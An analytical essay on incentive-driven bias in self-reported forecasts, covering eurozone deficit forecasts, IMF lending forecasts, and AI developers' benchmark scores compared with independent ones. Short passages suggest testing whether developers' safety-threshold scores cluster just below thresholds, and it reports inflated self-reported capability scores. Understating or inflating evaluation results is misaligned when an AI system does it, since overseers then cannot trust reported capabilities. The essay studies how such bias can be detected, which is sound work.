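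Much of the budget error came from overestimating growth. When growth fell one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance fell short by about half a percent of GDP. Overstating growth by 1.1 points would therefore account for roughly 0.6 points of the 0.8-point error at two years.

The errors were larger in booms. For each percentage point that output was above its long-run trend, the two-year budget forecast was too optimistic by another 0.26% of GDP. Frankel suggests that long horizons and booms leave more room for wishful thinking. But an honest forecaster who assumed current growth would continue would also do worst in booms and at long horizons, so these patterns alone don't show that the stake mattered.

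### A limit that rewards optimism

The euro area provides better evidence. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, members of the European Union (EU) must keep their deficits within 3% of GDP, but only countries that use the euro risk a fine for persistent breaches. All members send their forecasts to the European Commission, the EU's executive, each year.

Suppose a finance minister expects a deficit of 3.5% in two years. Publishing that figure would invite a reprimand and pressure to cut spending now. She can avoid both by publishing 2.8% instead. By the time the true figure appears, she may have left office, and if not, she can blame the economy. The deficit limit raises the gain from an optimistic forecast without changing anyone's forecasting model, so a purely methodological error should be the same with or without the limit.

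Frankel found that two-year budget forecasts from countries bound by the limit were about 0.9% of GDP more optimistic than other countries' forecasts, mostly because of booms. The differences at one and three years were smaller and could be due to chance. In the five years before countries joined the euro, their growth forecasts were too optimistic but their budget forecasts were not. Frankel's explanation is that admission depended on reported deficits, so countries had nothing to gain from a flattering forecast.

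In *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, Frankel and Schreger (2013) found that, after allowing for the state of the economy and the current deficit, forecasts by euro countries as a group were not significantly more optimistic than those by other European countries. The extra optimism came from euro countries whose deficits already exceeded 3% of GDP. Their forecasts were more optimistic than those of non-euro countries also over 3%, by about 1.8% of GDP one year ahead and about 2.2% two years ahead. Frankel and Schreger couldn't fully separate the effect of crossing the 3% limit from the effect of having a large deficit in the euro area.

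Before the financial crisis, euro governments only once forecast a deficit above the 3% limit two years ahead, although actual deficits often exceeded it. Some of these governments may have sincerely planned to get below the limit and failed. Frankel notes that officials may also publish an ambitious target to encourage discipline. Even if nobody lied, the error would still be incentive-driven, because the limit gave governments a reason to forecast a deficit below it.

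Other budget rules seem to have had the opposite effect. Among euro countries with deficits above 3%, those with strong national budget rules made less optimistic forecasts. Canada began overestimating its deficits in the mid-1990s, perhaps to reduce the risk of being embarrassed by missing its balanced-budget target.

### Private forecasters as a check

Private forecasters predict the same economy as governments but aren't subject to penalties under the Pact. Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, compared official forecasts with private ones made within two months of them, using data from Consensus Economics, which surveys forecasters every month. An earlier draft with the same title (Frankel and Schreger, 2014) used a larger sample for the budget balance. It included countries such as the United States that were later left out because their budget years differ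 from calendar years.

| Forecast for two years ahead | Government's overstatement | Private forecasters' overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, 10 countries (2016) | 1.06% of GDP | 0.58% |
| Budget balance, 17 countries (2014) | 0.66% | 0.49% |
| Growth, 23 countries (2016) | 1.24 points | 1.11 points |

Private forecasters' average budget error was 55% as large as the government's in the smaller sample and 74% as large in the larger one. For growth, it was 89% as large. Private forecasters, whom the Pact could not punish, therefore shared most of the over-optimism. The remaining gap is some evidence that governments' stake biased their forecasts, though official forecasts may also have been slightly out of date, since governments finish them some time before publishing the budget. But if private forecasters relied on official figures, they would have copied some of the governments'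 bias, and the gap would understate the stake's effect.

The forecasts near 3% are harder to explain unless the governments had a stake in them. Private forecasters predicted that euro countries would breach the 3% limit, and were usually right, while the governments avoided predicting it. Frankel and Schreger argue that governments were gaming the limit, because a general wish to make the economy look good would not explain why their forecasts stopped at 3%.

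Greece is an extreme case. In 2000 its government forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP the next year, below 1% the year after and a surplus in the third year. The deficit instead rose to between 4% and 5%. The government made similarly optimistic forecasts every year for the next decade. In 11 of the 12 years that Frankel and Schreger could compare, it also predicted faster growth than private forecasters did.

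### How much booms can explain

A sceptic could reply that everyone's models treat a temporary boom as a permanent improvement, so growth and tax revenue both fall short of forecasts when it ends. This would explain most of the error in growth forecasts, since private forecasters made nearly the same error. It could also explain part of the extra optimism in the euro area, where several countries had an especially severe slump after 2008.

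The way economists identify booms also makes the link between booms and forecast errors look stronger than it is. They fit a trend to many years of output, including years after the forecast. A later crash lowers the trend, so the forecast year looks more like a boom, and the same crash makes the forecast turn out too optimistic. Frankel and Schreger acknowledge that their measure uses later data but report that the results generally hold when they use recent growth instead.

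Frankel tried to show that officials were also too optimistic in slumps, which simply extending recent growth would not explain. The errors did increase as output moved further from its trend. But the test treated distances above and below the trend alike, so large errors in booms alone could have produced the result.

The sceptic's explanation doesn't account for the missing forecasts above 3%, because errors caused by a boom wouldn't be expected to stop at a legal limit. It also doesn't explain why governments were more optimistic than private forecasters who had lived through the same boom. The financial crisis alone doesn't explain the gap either. When Frankel and Schreger excluded 2008 and 2009, each extra point by which a government's two-year budget forecast exceeded the private one was still associated with about 1.1 points of extra error, although that estimate is imprecise. The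 evidence suggests that shared mistakes caused most of the average error, and that governments' stake in the forecasts added to it where they had most to gain.

### Chile's expert panels

In 2000 Chile adopted a rule based on its *structural* budget balance, which is what the balance would be if output and the price of copper, the country's main export, were at their long-run levels. The government can run a deficit larger than its target only if output is below trend or the price of copper is below its ten-year trend. When they are above trend, it must save the extra revenue.

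Suppose copper brings in revenue worth 8% of GDP at today's price but would bring in only 5% at the long-run price. Under Chile's budget rule, the government must save the difference. A minister who could declare today's price permanent would be free to spend it. Chile therefore gave the job of judging long-run levels to two panels of independent experts, one for copper and one for output. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, Frankel (2011) considers these panels, more than the budget rule, the key innovation.

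When copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008, Chile saved most of the extra revenue despite intense pressure to spend it, then spent heavily in the 2009 recession. Frankel found no general over-optimism in its official forecasts and no tendency for the errors to rise in booms. Chile's record proves that a government can save during a boom and avoid over-optimistic forecasts, but one country isn't enough to prove that the panels were the reason.

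Chile's one-year forecasts understated growth by 0.8 percentage points on average and the budget balance by 1.4% of GDP. But those averages cover 1977 to 2009, mostly before the reform. The panels also estimate long-run trends, whereas these errors are in forecasts for the following year.

Private forecasters were about as pessimistic as the government about Chile's budget. Over 15 years, they understated the balance by 0.94% of GDP, and the government understated it by 0.86%. Unexpectedly high copper prices could explain both errors. Over the 14 years for which Frankel and Schreger could match growth forecasts, the government slightly overestimated growth, by 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for private forecasters. A better test of the reform would be whether the gap between official and private forecasts changed after 2000. Even then, a government willing to give up control of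 its assumptions may already have been unusually careful with money.

### When independent forecasters inherit the bias

Many other countries have since created independent fiscal institutions, public bodies that make or check budget forecasts. The European Commission (2025) counts 31 in the EU. Frankel and Schreger found that among euro countries with deficits above 3%, the bias in official forecasts was smaller by almost 3% of GDP where such a body published its own budget forecasts. No EU government was legally bound to use those forecasts, so the threat of an embarrassing comparison may have been enough to reduce the bias. But Frankel and Schreger warn that countries that value honest forecasts may also be more likely to create such bodies.

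*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) covers 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Because countries created their institutions at different times, the study could compare those that had one with those that did not yet. The new institutions reduced errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending. This is much broader evidence than Chile's experience, but smaller errors can come from less scatter as well as less bias.

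The United Kingdom created its Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 to make official forecasts free of political influence. Because it started just after the financial crisis, its errors would probably have been smaller than those of the preceding years even without this independence. Comparing its forecasts with private ones for the same years would be more informative than comparing them with earlier official forecasts.

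Independent forecasters can show the same bias. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, studied forecasts by governments, the European Commission and the OECD for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007. The two international bodies had no elections to win in those countries, but their errors also followed the countries' electoral cycles.

Merola and Pérez explain this with a model in which the government has private information, such as early tax receipts, but adds a political bias to its forecast. Suppose an outsider working from public data is typically wrong by 2 points in either direction, while the government's figure is always 1 point too optimistic. Copying the government's figure would make the outsider more accurate, but also consistently too optimistic. If outsiders knew the size of the bias, they could subtract it, but they can't easily tell how much of the government's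 optimism comes from real information.

In *Does the Stability and Growth Pact induce a bias in the EC's fiscal forecasts?*, Gilbert and de Jong (2014) tested whether the 3% deficit limit affected the European Commission's forecasts for 27 EU countries. They used earlier economic data to estimate which governments expected to exceed the limit, so that later surprises would not determine the grouping. For euro countries expecting to exceed it, the Commission's current-year forecasts were too optimistic by about 1.3% of GDP. They could not establish such a bias for countries outside the euro.

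The Commission made both sets of forecasts, so a general fault in its methods can't easily explain the difference. More likely, its staff relied on information from governments that risked a fine. The contrast is less clear before the crisis, when the estimate for non-euro countries was similar in size but too imprecise to rule out chance. The bias seemed smaller in euro countries with independent fiscal councils, perhaps because the Commission had better information.

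Politicians can also exploit the rules that independent forecasters must follow. Frankel describes how American politicians gave tax cuts false expiry dates, which forced the Congressional Budget Office to forecast a limited loss of revenue. Meanwhile, the politicians said publicly that they intended to extend the cuts.

### What made the inference possible

Economists could identify the stake's influence because they had hundreds of forecasts, the actual outcomes, and private forecasters who faced the same events. The Pact's limit, which everyone knew in advance, also gave some governments more to gain from optimistic forecasts than others. Institutional changes provided weaker evidence because governments chose whether and when to make them.

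Researchers could look for a similar pattern in AI assessments. If a developer's policy requires costly safeguards once a model's score passes a fixed threshold, they could check whether its published scores cluster just below that threshold while outsiders' scores for the same models do not. They would need many models and comparable tests, and would still have to check whether the outsiders relied on information from the developer.

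## The IMF's examinations of its own forecasts

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty. Twice a year, in its *World Economic Outlook*, it also forecasts growth and inflation for almost all its member countries, including those that don't borrow from it. An optimistic forecast for a borrower helps to justify the loan, an incentive that is absent for countries that owe the Fund nothing. If the Fund's economists treat borrowers and non-borrowers alike in every other way, a difference in forecast errors between the two groups would be evidence that the loans influenced the forecasts.

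The Fund created an Independent Evaluation Office in 2001 to examine its work. The Office is independent of the Fund's managers and works at arm's length from the Executive Board, though it supports the Board's oversight work. This protects the evaluators from the staff whose forecasts they judge, but less well from the member governments, which the Board's directors represent and some of which also have a stake in the forecasts.

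### How the Fund makes a forecast

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Forecasts* (2014) describes how the IMF makes its forecasts. A *desk economist*, responsible for one country, receives shared assumptions about matters such as commodity prices and the world economy. The economist combines these with information from the country's government, usually in a spreadsheet and with a lot of judgement. Colleagues then check that the forecasts for different countries are consistent with each other.

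Desk economists use much the same methods when the Fund is preparing a loan. But an ordinary forecast assumes that current policies will continue, while a forecast for a borrower assumes that the government will carry out the policies it has promised in return for the loan. The Fund's team also negotiates the borrower's forecast with the government. Comparing the two groups of forecasts therefore shows the effect of the stakes less clearly than it would if only the stakes differed.

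Governments seem to prefer optimistic forecasts. When the Office surveyed officials in member countries, 18% called the Fund's growth forecasts for their own country consistently too low and only 6% called them consistently too high. In 2013, India's finance minister publicly objected after the Fund cut its forecast for Indian growth from 5.6% to 3.8% within a few months. Most officials still thought the forecasts were free of political influence.

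### Errors in recessions and in other years

The Office's chapter *The Quality of IMF Forecasts* compared forecasts of economic growth with the outcomes from 1991 to 2011. It subtracted the forecast from the outcome, so a negative number in its tables means the forecast was too high. The median error in the spring forecasts for the following year was −0.29 percentage points. In recessions it was −6.27, and in all other years it was zero. The table below reverses the signs, so a positive number is an overstatement of growth.

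| Countries | All years | Recessions | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 points | 6.27 | 0.00 |
| Advanced | 0.30 | 4.14 | 0.00 |
| Emerging and developing | 0.04 | 6.50 | −0.30 |
| Low-income | 0.50 | 7.03 | 0.11 |
| With IMF lending programmes | 0.43 | 7.03 | 0.07 |

Countries with lending programmes received slightly more optimistic forecasts than the membership as a whole, but the difference almost disappears outside recessions.

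Removing the recessions makes any forecaster look less optimistic, because it discards the years that turned out worst. Suppose an economy grows by 4% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 3% in the tenth, and nobody can predict which year will be the bad one. Average growth is 3.3%. A forecaster who always predicts 3.3% has no bias, but is 0.7 points too low in normal years and 6.3 points too high in the recession. A forecaster who always predicts 4% is exactly right in normal years and 7 points too high in the recession, an average overstatement of 0.7 points. The Fund's median error of zero outside recessions looks more like the second forecaster's record. We would expect that record from economists who honestly predict the most likely outcome, but their forecasts would still be too high on average.

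The size and direction of the error also changed over time. Forecasts were mostly too optimistic in the 1990s and too pessimistic for several years in the mid-2000s, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. A study of 1990 to 2003 that the Fund commissioned from the economist Allan Timmermann found a systematic tendency to overstate growth. This tendency became much weaker once the Office added later years.

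The Office then compared the Fund's forecasts with those of the private forecasters surveyed by Consensus Economics. Their spring forecasts were about equally accurate. The Fund's autumn forecasts were slightly more accurate than the private forecasts published in September and slightly less accurate than those published in October. For almost all G20 economies, the Fund and the private forecasters made errors of similar size in the same years.

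The Office concluded that the Fund had no consistent institutional bias, because the errors depended heavily on recessions and varied by period and region. The change of direction in the 2000s is good evidence against a constant political bias, since the Fund had no obvious reason to stop wanting its members to look successful. The resemblance to private forecasts is weaker evidence, because each group can see the other's figures. Timmermann found that both sets of forecasts contained useful information, so the Fund wasn't simply copying. Partial copying could still make their errors similar.

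### Why economists avoid predicting recessions

The Fund's staff told the Office that a desk economist may hesitate to depart from the private consensus, because "rocking the boat" means writing long justifications for reviewers. This requirement applies equally to unusually high and unusually low forecasts. But the Office suggests that economists may fear more embarrassment from wrongly predicting a recession than from wrongly predicting a boom. A published forecast of recession might also help cause one.

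Incentives may therefore contribute to the errors even if nobody is trying to please a government. Private forecasters have the same reason to stay close to the consensus, which would explain why they also failed to predict recessions. If so, comparing the Fund's forecasts with theirs can't reveal this bias.

The Office had already seen evidence of this fear in its 2011 evaluation of the Fund's work before the financial crisis. That evaluation blamed groupthink, and it also found that the Fund's incentives discouraged a candid exchange of ideas. According to a passage quoted in the later evaluation, expressing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career".

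Fear and groupthink would produce the same published forecasts. A frightened economist sees the danger but keeps quiet, while one who has absorbed the group's view doesn't see it. Protecting dissenters would help with fear but do little about groupthink. An investigator could tell the two apart by comparing the published forecasts with economists' private drafts from before any colleague had reviewed them. If the drafts contained more warnings, the review process was probably suppressing them.

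Some of the error came from inexperience. The Office matched forecasts from 2007 to 2011 with the records of the economists who made them, and found that more experienced staff made smaller errors. Yet new desk economists often had to rely on whatever their predecessors chose to pass on. Only half of those surveyed said anyone had analysed past errors for their country during their time in the job.

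### Forecasts attached to loans

*IMF Forecasts in the Context of Program Countries* (Luna, 2014), a background paper for the evaluation, examined 103 lending programmes from 2002 to 2011. Programmes with *exceptional access*, meaning loans above the Fund's normal limits, made up less than 15% of the total but received more than 80% of the money.

Luna compared the forecasts made at the start of each programme with those made at its first review, usually about three months later. The estimates below allow for the number of weeks left in the period each forecast covered.

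| Growth forecast | At the start | At the first review |
|---|---|---|
| Current year, largest loans | 2.8 points too high | About right |
| Current year, other loans | 1.0 too low | 1.2 too low |
| Following year, largest loans | 0.7 too high | 0.2 too high |
| Following year, other loans | 0.7 too high | 0.2 too high |

Only two of these errors, both in forecasts for the current year, are too large to attribute comfortably to chance. The early forecasts were too optimistic about the largest borrowers, and the later ones were too pessimistic about the others.

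The correction at the first review fits an explanation Luna gave before running the test: the Fund's team at first needs the borrower's government, its public and the Executive Board to accept the programme, and an optimistic forecast is less useful once they have. In interviews, staff and officials gave the evaluators similar reasons for optimism. Some said the Fund could not risk setting off a crisis by publishing a bleak forecast.

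The interviews also suggest how the forecasts become optimistic. Staff in the Board directors' offices said that the Fund's team usually arrives with more cautious figures than the government's and then agrees to more optimistic ones. How easily the two sides agree depends partly on their "chemistry", particularly on how friendly and available the head of the Fund's team (the *mission chief*) is. The interviews are more direct evidence of motive than any pattern of errors, though they can't show how large the effect was.

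The obvious alternative explanation for the correction is new information, since economists know much more about how bad the year will be three months into a crisis. In Luna's data, optimism fell by about 0.03 points per week, or 0.4 points over three months, far less than the 2.9-point correction for the largest loans. But the weekly figure is an average for all the loans, and news may arrive much faster in the severe crises that lead to very large ones.

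The Fund's stake does not easily explain its forecasts for the following year. These were no more optimistic for the largest borrowers than for the others, although a more distant forecast leaves more room for wishful thinking and takes longer to disprove. Bad data would explain the pattern better, because early in a crisis official statistics often make the economy look healthier than it is, and this would mostly affect the forecast for the current year.

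Private forecasters weren't consistently more cautious either. Luna could compare the Fund's forecasts with private ones for nine large borrowers at the start of their programmes. The Fund was more optimistic about the current year in four cases and about the following year in only two. By the first review, it had corrected most of its errors, while the private forecasts had hardly changed.

The forecasts assume that borrowers will keep their promises, so some economists blame the optimism on borrowers who didn't. Golosov and King tested this explanation in an earlier study that Luna reviews, using forecasts of tax revenue in low-income countries. Revenue fell short of the forecasts even in programmes that governments completed normally, so broken promises can't be the whole explanation.

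The budget forecasts are stronger evidence that the stake matters. The Fund often sets a borrower a target for its budget balance but not for growth. Luna therefore expected negotiators to make budget forecasts too pessimistic, so that the targets would be easy to meet. In the largest programmes, the budget balance for the current year did turn out about 3.8% of GDP better than first forecast, and the pessimism persisted at the first review. Overestimating growth should have made the budget forecasts too optimistic, because higher growth brings in more tax. However, governments also try harder to meet a target when their next payment depends on it, so some of these forecasts may have been what the economists honestly expected.

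### Whether the loans undercut the general verdict

The Office's finding of no general bias gives every country equal weight. Suppose that 15 large programmes out of the 103 overstated growth by 2.8 points and the other 88 understated it by 1 point, in line with Luna's estimates for the current year. The average programme would then have understated growth by about 0.4 points. But if the 15 large programmes received 85% of the money, the average forecast weighted by lending would have been 2.2 points too high. The weighted average is more useful for judging whether forecasts distorted the Fund's lending.

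The lending cases don't contradict the Office's verdict on the forecasts as a whole, but they limit what a reader can conclude from it. The Fund was most optimistic where it had the most at stake, but those cases were also the worst crises. With only about 15 of them, Luna could not separate the effect of the Fund's stake from the effect of the crisis. A better test would compare these countries with others in equally severe crises that did not borrow from the Fund.

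The timing test would also be useful for AI. If a developer estimates a model's danger just before deciding whether to release it and again three months later, an investigator could check whether the estimate rises once the decision no longer depends on it. Outside testers would need to make estimates on the same two dates to show how much of the change came from new information.

### Votes, debts and inflation forecasts

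The Fund could also favour some countries and still have an average error of zero, if it were too optimistic about the friends of its main shareholders and equally pessimistic about everyone else. Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, looked for such favouritism in autumn forecasts for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. The United States held about 17% of the votes at the Fund, enough to veto major decisions. The study measured each country's closeness to the United States by how often the two voted alike in the United Nations General Assembly, counting agreement as 1, disagreement as 0, and an abstention or absence as 0.5.

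They also tested for *defensive forecasting*, which means predicting good results for countries that already owe the Fund money so that its past loans look sound. Critics had earlier accused the Fund of defensive lending, which means making new loans so that borrowers can repay old ones.

The clearest political result concerned inflation forecasts before elections, when a government would most like a low figure. In one of the two main estimates, Dreher and colleagues found that:

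effect of an approaching election on the inflation forecast = 5.8 − 11.1 × voting score

An approaching election would add about 3.4 percentage points to the forecast's error for Kenya, which had a voting score of 0.21 in 2002. It would subtract only about 0.2 for Poland, which voted with the United States about half the time (a score of 0.54 in 2000). The difference comes mostly from unfavourable forecasts for countries that often oppose the United States. The Fund's economists may also expect governments to spend more before elections and simply overestimate the resulting inflation in some countries.

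The evidence for defensive forecasting is weaker. Countries that accounted for more of the Fund's outstanding credit received lower inflation forecasts, but this link was statistically significant in only one of the two main estimates and did not appear in the growth forecasts. In one estimate, countries that had spent more consecutive years under Fund programmes received growth forecasts that were too pessimistic, the opposite of what Dreher and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that the Fund may be more careful with growth forecasts because people debate them more. That is possible, but explanations like this can also be used to save a theory after its prediction fails.

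Even the result for loans has an innocent explanation. A forecast for a borrower assumes that the Fund's recommended policies will work, and staff who sincerely believe in them will expect inflation to fall. Countries with fixed exchange rates also received lower inflation forecasts. Dreher and colleagues similarly concede that the Fund may have wanted to avoid starting a run on these countries' currencies, or that its staff may have had too much faith in fixed rates.

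Votes at the United Nations may not measure political favour well, because many are on matters of little importance to the United States. Dreher and colleagues reply that earlier researchers got similar results whether they used all the votes or only the important ones. They add that the State Department's list of important votes may be a poor guide, since it is mainly the Treasury that directs American policy at the Fund.

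Changes in the Assembly's agenda are a more serious problem. If the Assembly votes on more resolutions that the United States opposes almost alone, nearly every country's score will fall, even if no country's relations with the United States have changed. Dreher and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, so such changes could affect their results. Adjusting for each year would have removed the part of the change that all countries shared, but they left this adjustment out because it was not statistically significant when they tested it.

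The growth results are also unstable. A rise of 0.1 in a country's voting score came with growth forecasts that were 2.1 points more optimistic in one estimate and 0.2 points more optimistic in the other. When Dreher and colleagues left out countries with a high credit risk, the relationship in the first estimate reversed. Since they studied only the Fund's forecasts, they couldn't tell whether private forecasters made the same errors about the same countries. If so, pressure from the Fund's shareholders would be an unlikely cause of the errors.

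### A modelling error that looked like politics

After the financial crisis, many European governments cut spending and raised taxes to reduce their deficits, and several of them were borrowing from the Fund. Their economies then did worse than the Fund had predicted. A critic could easily have concluded that the Fund had played down the harm from policies it supported.

Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, proposed a different explanation. Olivier Blanchard then headed the Fund's research department. A *fiscal multiplier* is how much output falls for each unit of deficit reduction, so with a multiplier of 0.5, a cut worth 1% of GDP reduces output by 0.5%. Cuts probably reduced output more than usual after the crisis, because interest rates were near zero and central banks had little room to lower them to compensate.

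They tested this with forecasts that the Fund made in early 2010 for 26 European economies, using the equation:

outcome − growth forecast = a + b × planned deficit reduction

If forecasters had used the right multiplier, b would be zero, because the forecast would already include the effect of the planned cuts. Blanchard and Leigh estimated b at −1.1, which means that for each extra 1% of GDP in planned cuts, output over the two years fell short of the forecast by about 1.1%.

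Blanchard and Leigh think that the Fund's forecasters were implicitly using a multiplier of about 0.5, although the Fund doesn't enter one explicit multiplier into its forecasts. The true multiplier would then have been about 1.6. A country that planned to cut its deficit by 3% of GDP would have expected to lose 1.5% of its output but lost 4.8%, so the forecast would have been 3.3 percentage points too high. The countries with the largest cuts would have received the most optimistic forecasts, even if nobody had tried to favour them.

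Blanchard and Leigh made two comparisons that help to separate this explanation from a political one. In the first, they left out the five countries with Fund programmes (Greece, Iceland, Ireland, Portugal and Romania). The estimate shrank from −1.1 to −0.8 but remained statistically significant, so most of the effect was present in countries where the Fund had no loan to defend. The difference between the two estimates could reflect some extra optimism about borrowers, or it could be due to chance.

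Second, they repeated the test with forecasts by the European Commission, the OECD and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a private company. All had underestimated the damage, with estimates of b between −1.1 and −0.4. The private company had no loans to protect, so a shared mistake about multipliers is the most natural explanation. But the effect was largest for the Fund and the Commission, so a stake in the policies could have added to the error.

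The mistake seems to have been limited to advanced economies after the crisis. Blanchard and Leigh found no sign of it in forecasts from 1997 to 2008, when a multiplier of 0.5 may have been about right, or in 14 emerging economies after the crisis. Greece was the only advanced economy among the nine large borrowers for which Luna compared IMF and private forecasts, so the mistake probably explains little of the IMF's optimism about them.

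The result may also depend on a few countries. When Blanchard and Leigh left out Germany and Greece, which had the largest changes in policy, the estimate was still −0.8. But later work at the OECD suggests the finding depends on including Greece, according to an article on VoxEU, a site where economists discuss research. Blanchard and Leigh also found a weaker effect in forecasts from 2011 and 2012, perhaps because forecasters had begun to learn from their mistakes.

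The Fund's admission is more credible because it went against the Fund's interest, although admitting to a faulty model is less embarrassing than admitting to political favouritism. The comparison with other forecasters is more persuasive than the admission, as are the data and code that Blanchard and Leigh published so that anyone could check their work.

### How the Fund reviews its own lending

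Most of the Fund's reviews of its own lending were much less searching. Its rules require staff to look back at the forecasts in long-running and exceptionally large programmes. Luna read the 42 reviews completed between 2006 and 2013 and found only one that used a statistical test. Most simply listed unexpected shocks that had made the forecast wrong.

A list of explanations for individual forecast errors can be accurate and still miss a bias. Reviewers can attribute any single overestimate of growth to some drought, bank failure or fall in exports. Only the average error over many programmes could reveal a bias, and reviewers don't have to calculate that average when they explain each case separately.

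The rules called for each review to include the borrowing government's comments, and 32 of the 42 did. Only seven governments mentioned the forecasts, and six of these criticised the review's account of the forecasts. Four complained that the Fund had been too optimistic about growth or revenue, and two complained that it had been too pessimistic. Seven comments are too few to measure a bias, but they show that a borrower doesn't always welcome an optimistic forecast. If the Fund expects too much revenue, it may set a budget target that the government can meet only with deeper cuts.

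The Executive Board welcomed the 2014 evaluation's broadly positive findings. According to the summary published by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the directors also acknowledged the early optimism about the largest borrowers and low-income countries more generally.

Outsiders would have struggled to do the same work, because the Office relied on the Fund's internal website for complete records of old forecasts, and the forecasts from each review of a loan were available only on request. The Office recommended that the Fund publish both. Without the review forecasts, outsiders could not have seen that the optimism about the largest borrowers disappeared within months of the loan's approval.

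## Developers' capability scores compared with independent scores

The simplest check on a developer's benchmark score is for someone else to run the same benchmark on the same model. If a commercial stake biases the scores, developers' scores should be higher than independent ones. Such gaps are easy to find, but their cause is hard to determine because the two parties seldom run the test in exactly the same way.

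### One science test, run twice

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists can answer and most other people can't. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested and compared the developer's published score with its own. The standard errors below are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
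|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI tested each gap between a developer's score and the independent score separately, found none that was statistically significant, and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. But a test on one model can detect only a large gap. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to exceed about 5.3 points to be significant, so if every developer had added 3 points to its score, most of the gaps would still not have been significant.

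Averaging the gaps gives a more sensitive test. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that the company had endorsed, which leaves seven self-reported scores. Their average gap is +1.1 points, with a standard error of:

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7 ≈ 1.0

The 95% range therefore runs from about −0.9 to +3.1 points. That excludes an average overstatement of 4 or 5 points on this test, but not one of 2 points or zero.

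The range is probably too wide. Epoch AI's standard errors are about as large as we would expect from luck in which 198 questions the test contains. The developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, so this luck affects both scores and cancels out of the gap between them. The seven gaps vary much less than the standard errors imply, with a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. Calculated from that spread, the range is about 0.2 to 2.1 points, which suggests a small but real overstatement, equivalent to two questions out of 198.

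The comparison uses only one model from each developer, so a single unusual case could change the answer. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test settings, which it couldn't identify because the people who run benchmarks often don't publish them. Using this model instead of Opus 4.1 to represent Anthropic would have made the average gap 2.3 points.

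### A larger collection of scores

In *About This Project*, Donahue (2026) describes a much larger comparison done for SPAR, an AI safety research fellowship. Donahue matched developers' own scores, taken from a website that collects them, with independent scores, many from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Across 194 pairs, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55 points.

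An interval of that width implies that the individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is much larger than the average gap. The interval is also somewhat too narrow if it treats the pairs as independent, because the 194 pairs come from only 15 benchmarks, and the same fault can affect all the pairs that share a benchmark.

SPAR's website gives inconsistent figures for the average gap. *How We Built This* describes a model with a published score of 83.7% on GPQA Diamond and an independent score of 83.5%, and calls the 0.2-point difference typical of the average. That looks like a mistake, because an average of 0.2 is incompatible with the published interval and the other two pages both give 5.0. A gap of 0.2 could still be common, because the distribution of gaps is skewed towards large overstatements. For example, if three-quarters of the pairs had a gap of 1 point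 and the rest had a gap of 17, the average would be 5.

Smaller inconsistencies, such as 447 models on one page and 449 on another, may come from different versions of the dataset. The number of pairs is 194 throughout.

Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers (the website gives two p-values for this comparison, 0.29 and 0.13). The result counts against the idea that only Chinese developers exaggerate. It doesn't show why the scores are too high, because developers in both countries want to sell their models and also know how to get the best performance from them.

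To separate these causes, we would want the average gap for pairs in which both parties used the same method. SPAR graded each pair on whether the model, benchmark version and test method matched, but its headline average combines certain and doubtful matches. An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, made many of these judgements. The project's own audit found 27 problems with its methods, including a tendency to pick the versions of models that reason at length. The 5-point average is therefore good evidence that published scores tend to exceed standardised ones, but it doesn't show how much of the difference would remain if the methods were identical.

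### Why a careful outsider may get a lower score

Scores on GPQA Diamond are unusually easy to reproduce, because the tester only has to give the model a multiple-choice question and record the letter it answers with. When Epoch AI tested one of OpenAI's open-weight models with different prompts and settings, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce. Epoch AI's scores closely match developers' scores on this test, but they may not match as closely on tests that are harder to reproduce.

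The scaffold matters much more when a model has to work through a long task. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark described earlier, changing only the scaffold altered GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The effect was even larger in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Foundation found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one. OpenAI published a score of 99.99%, which is 37 points above the standard result but almost exactly matches the Foundation's own result with the powerful scaffold.

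The interface testers use to send requests to a model can also affect its score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface instead of the one most testers use. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, in which the model deals with a simulated customer. Both companies measured these effects themselves and would benefit if outsiders adopted the higher-scoring setup, so independent measurements would be more convincing.

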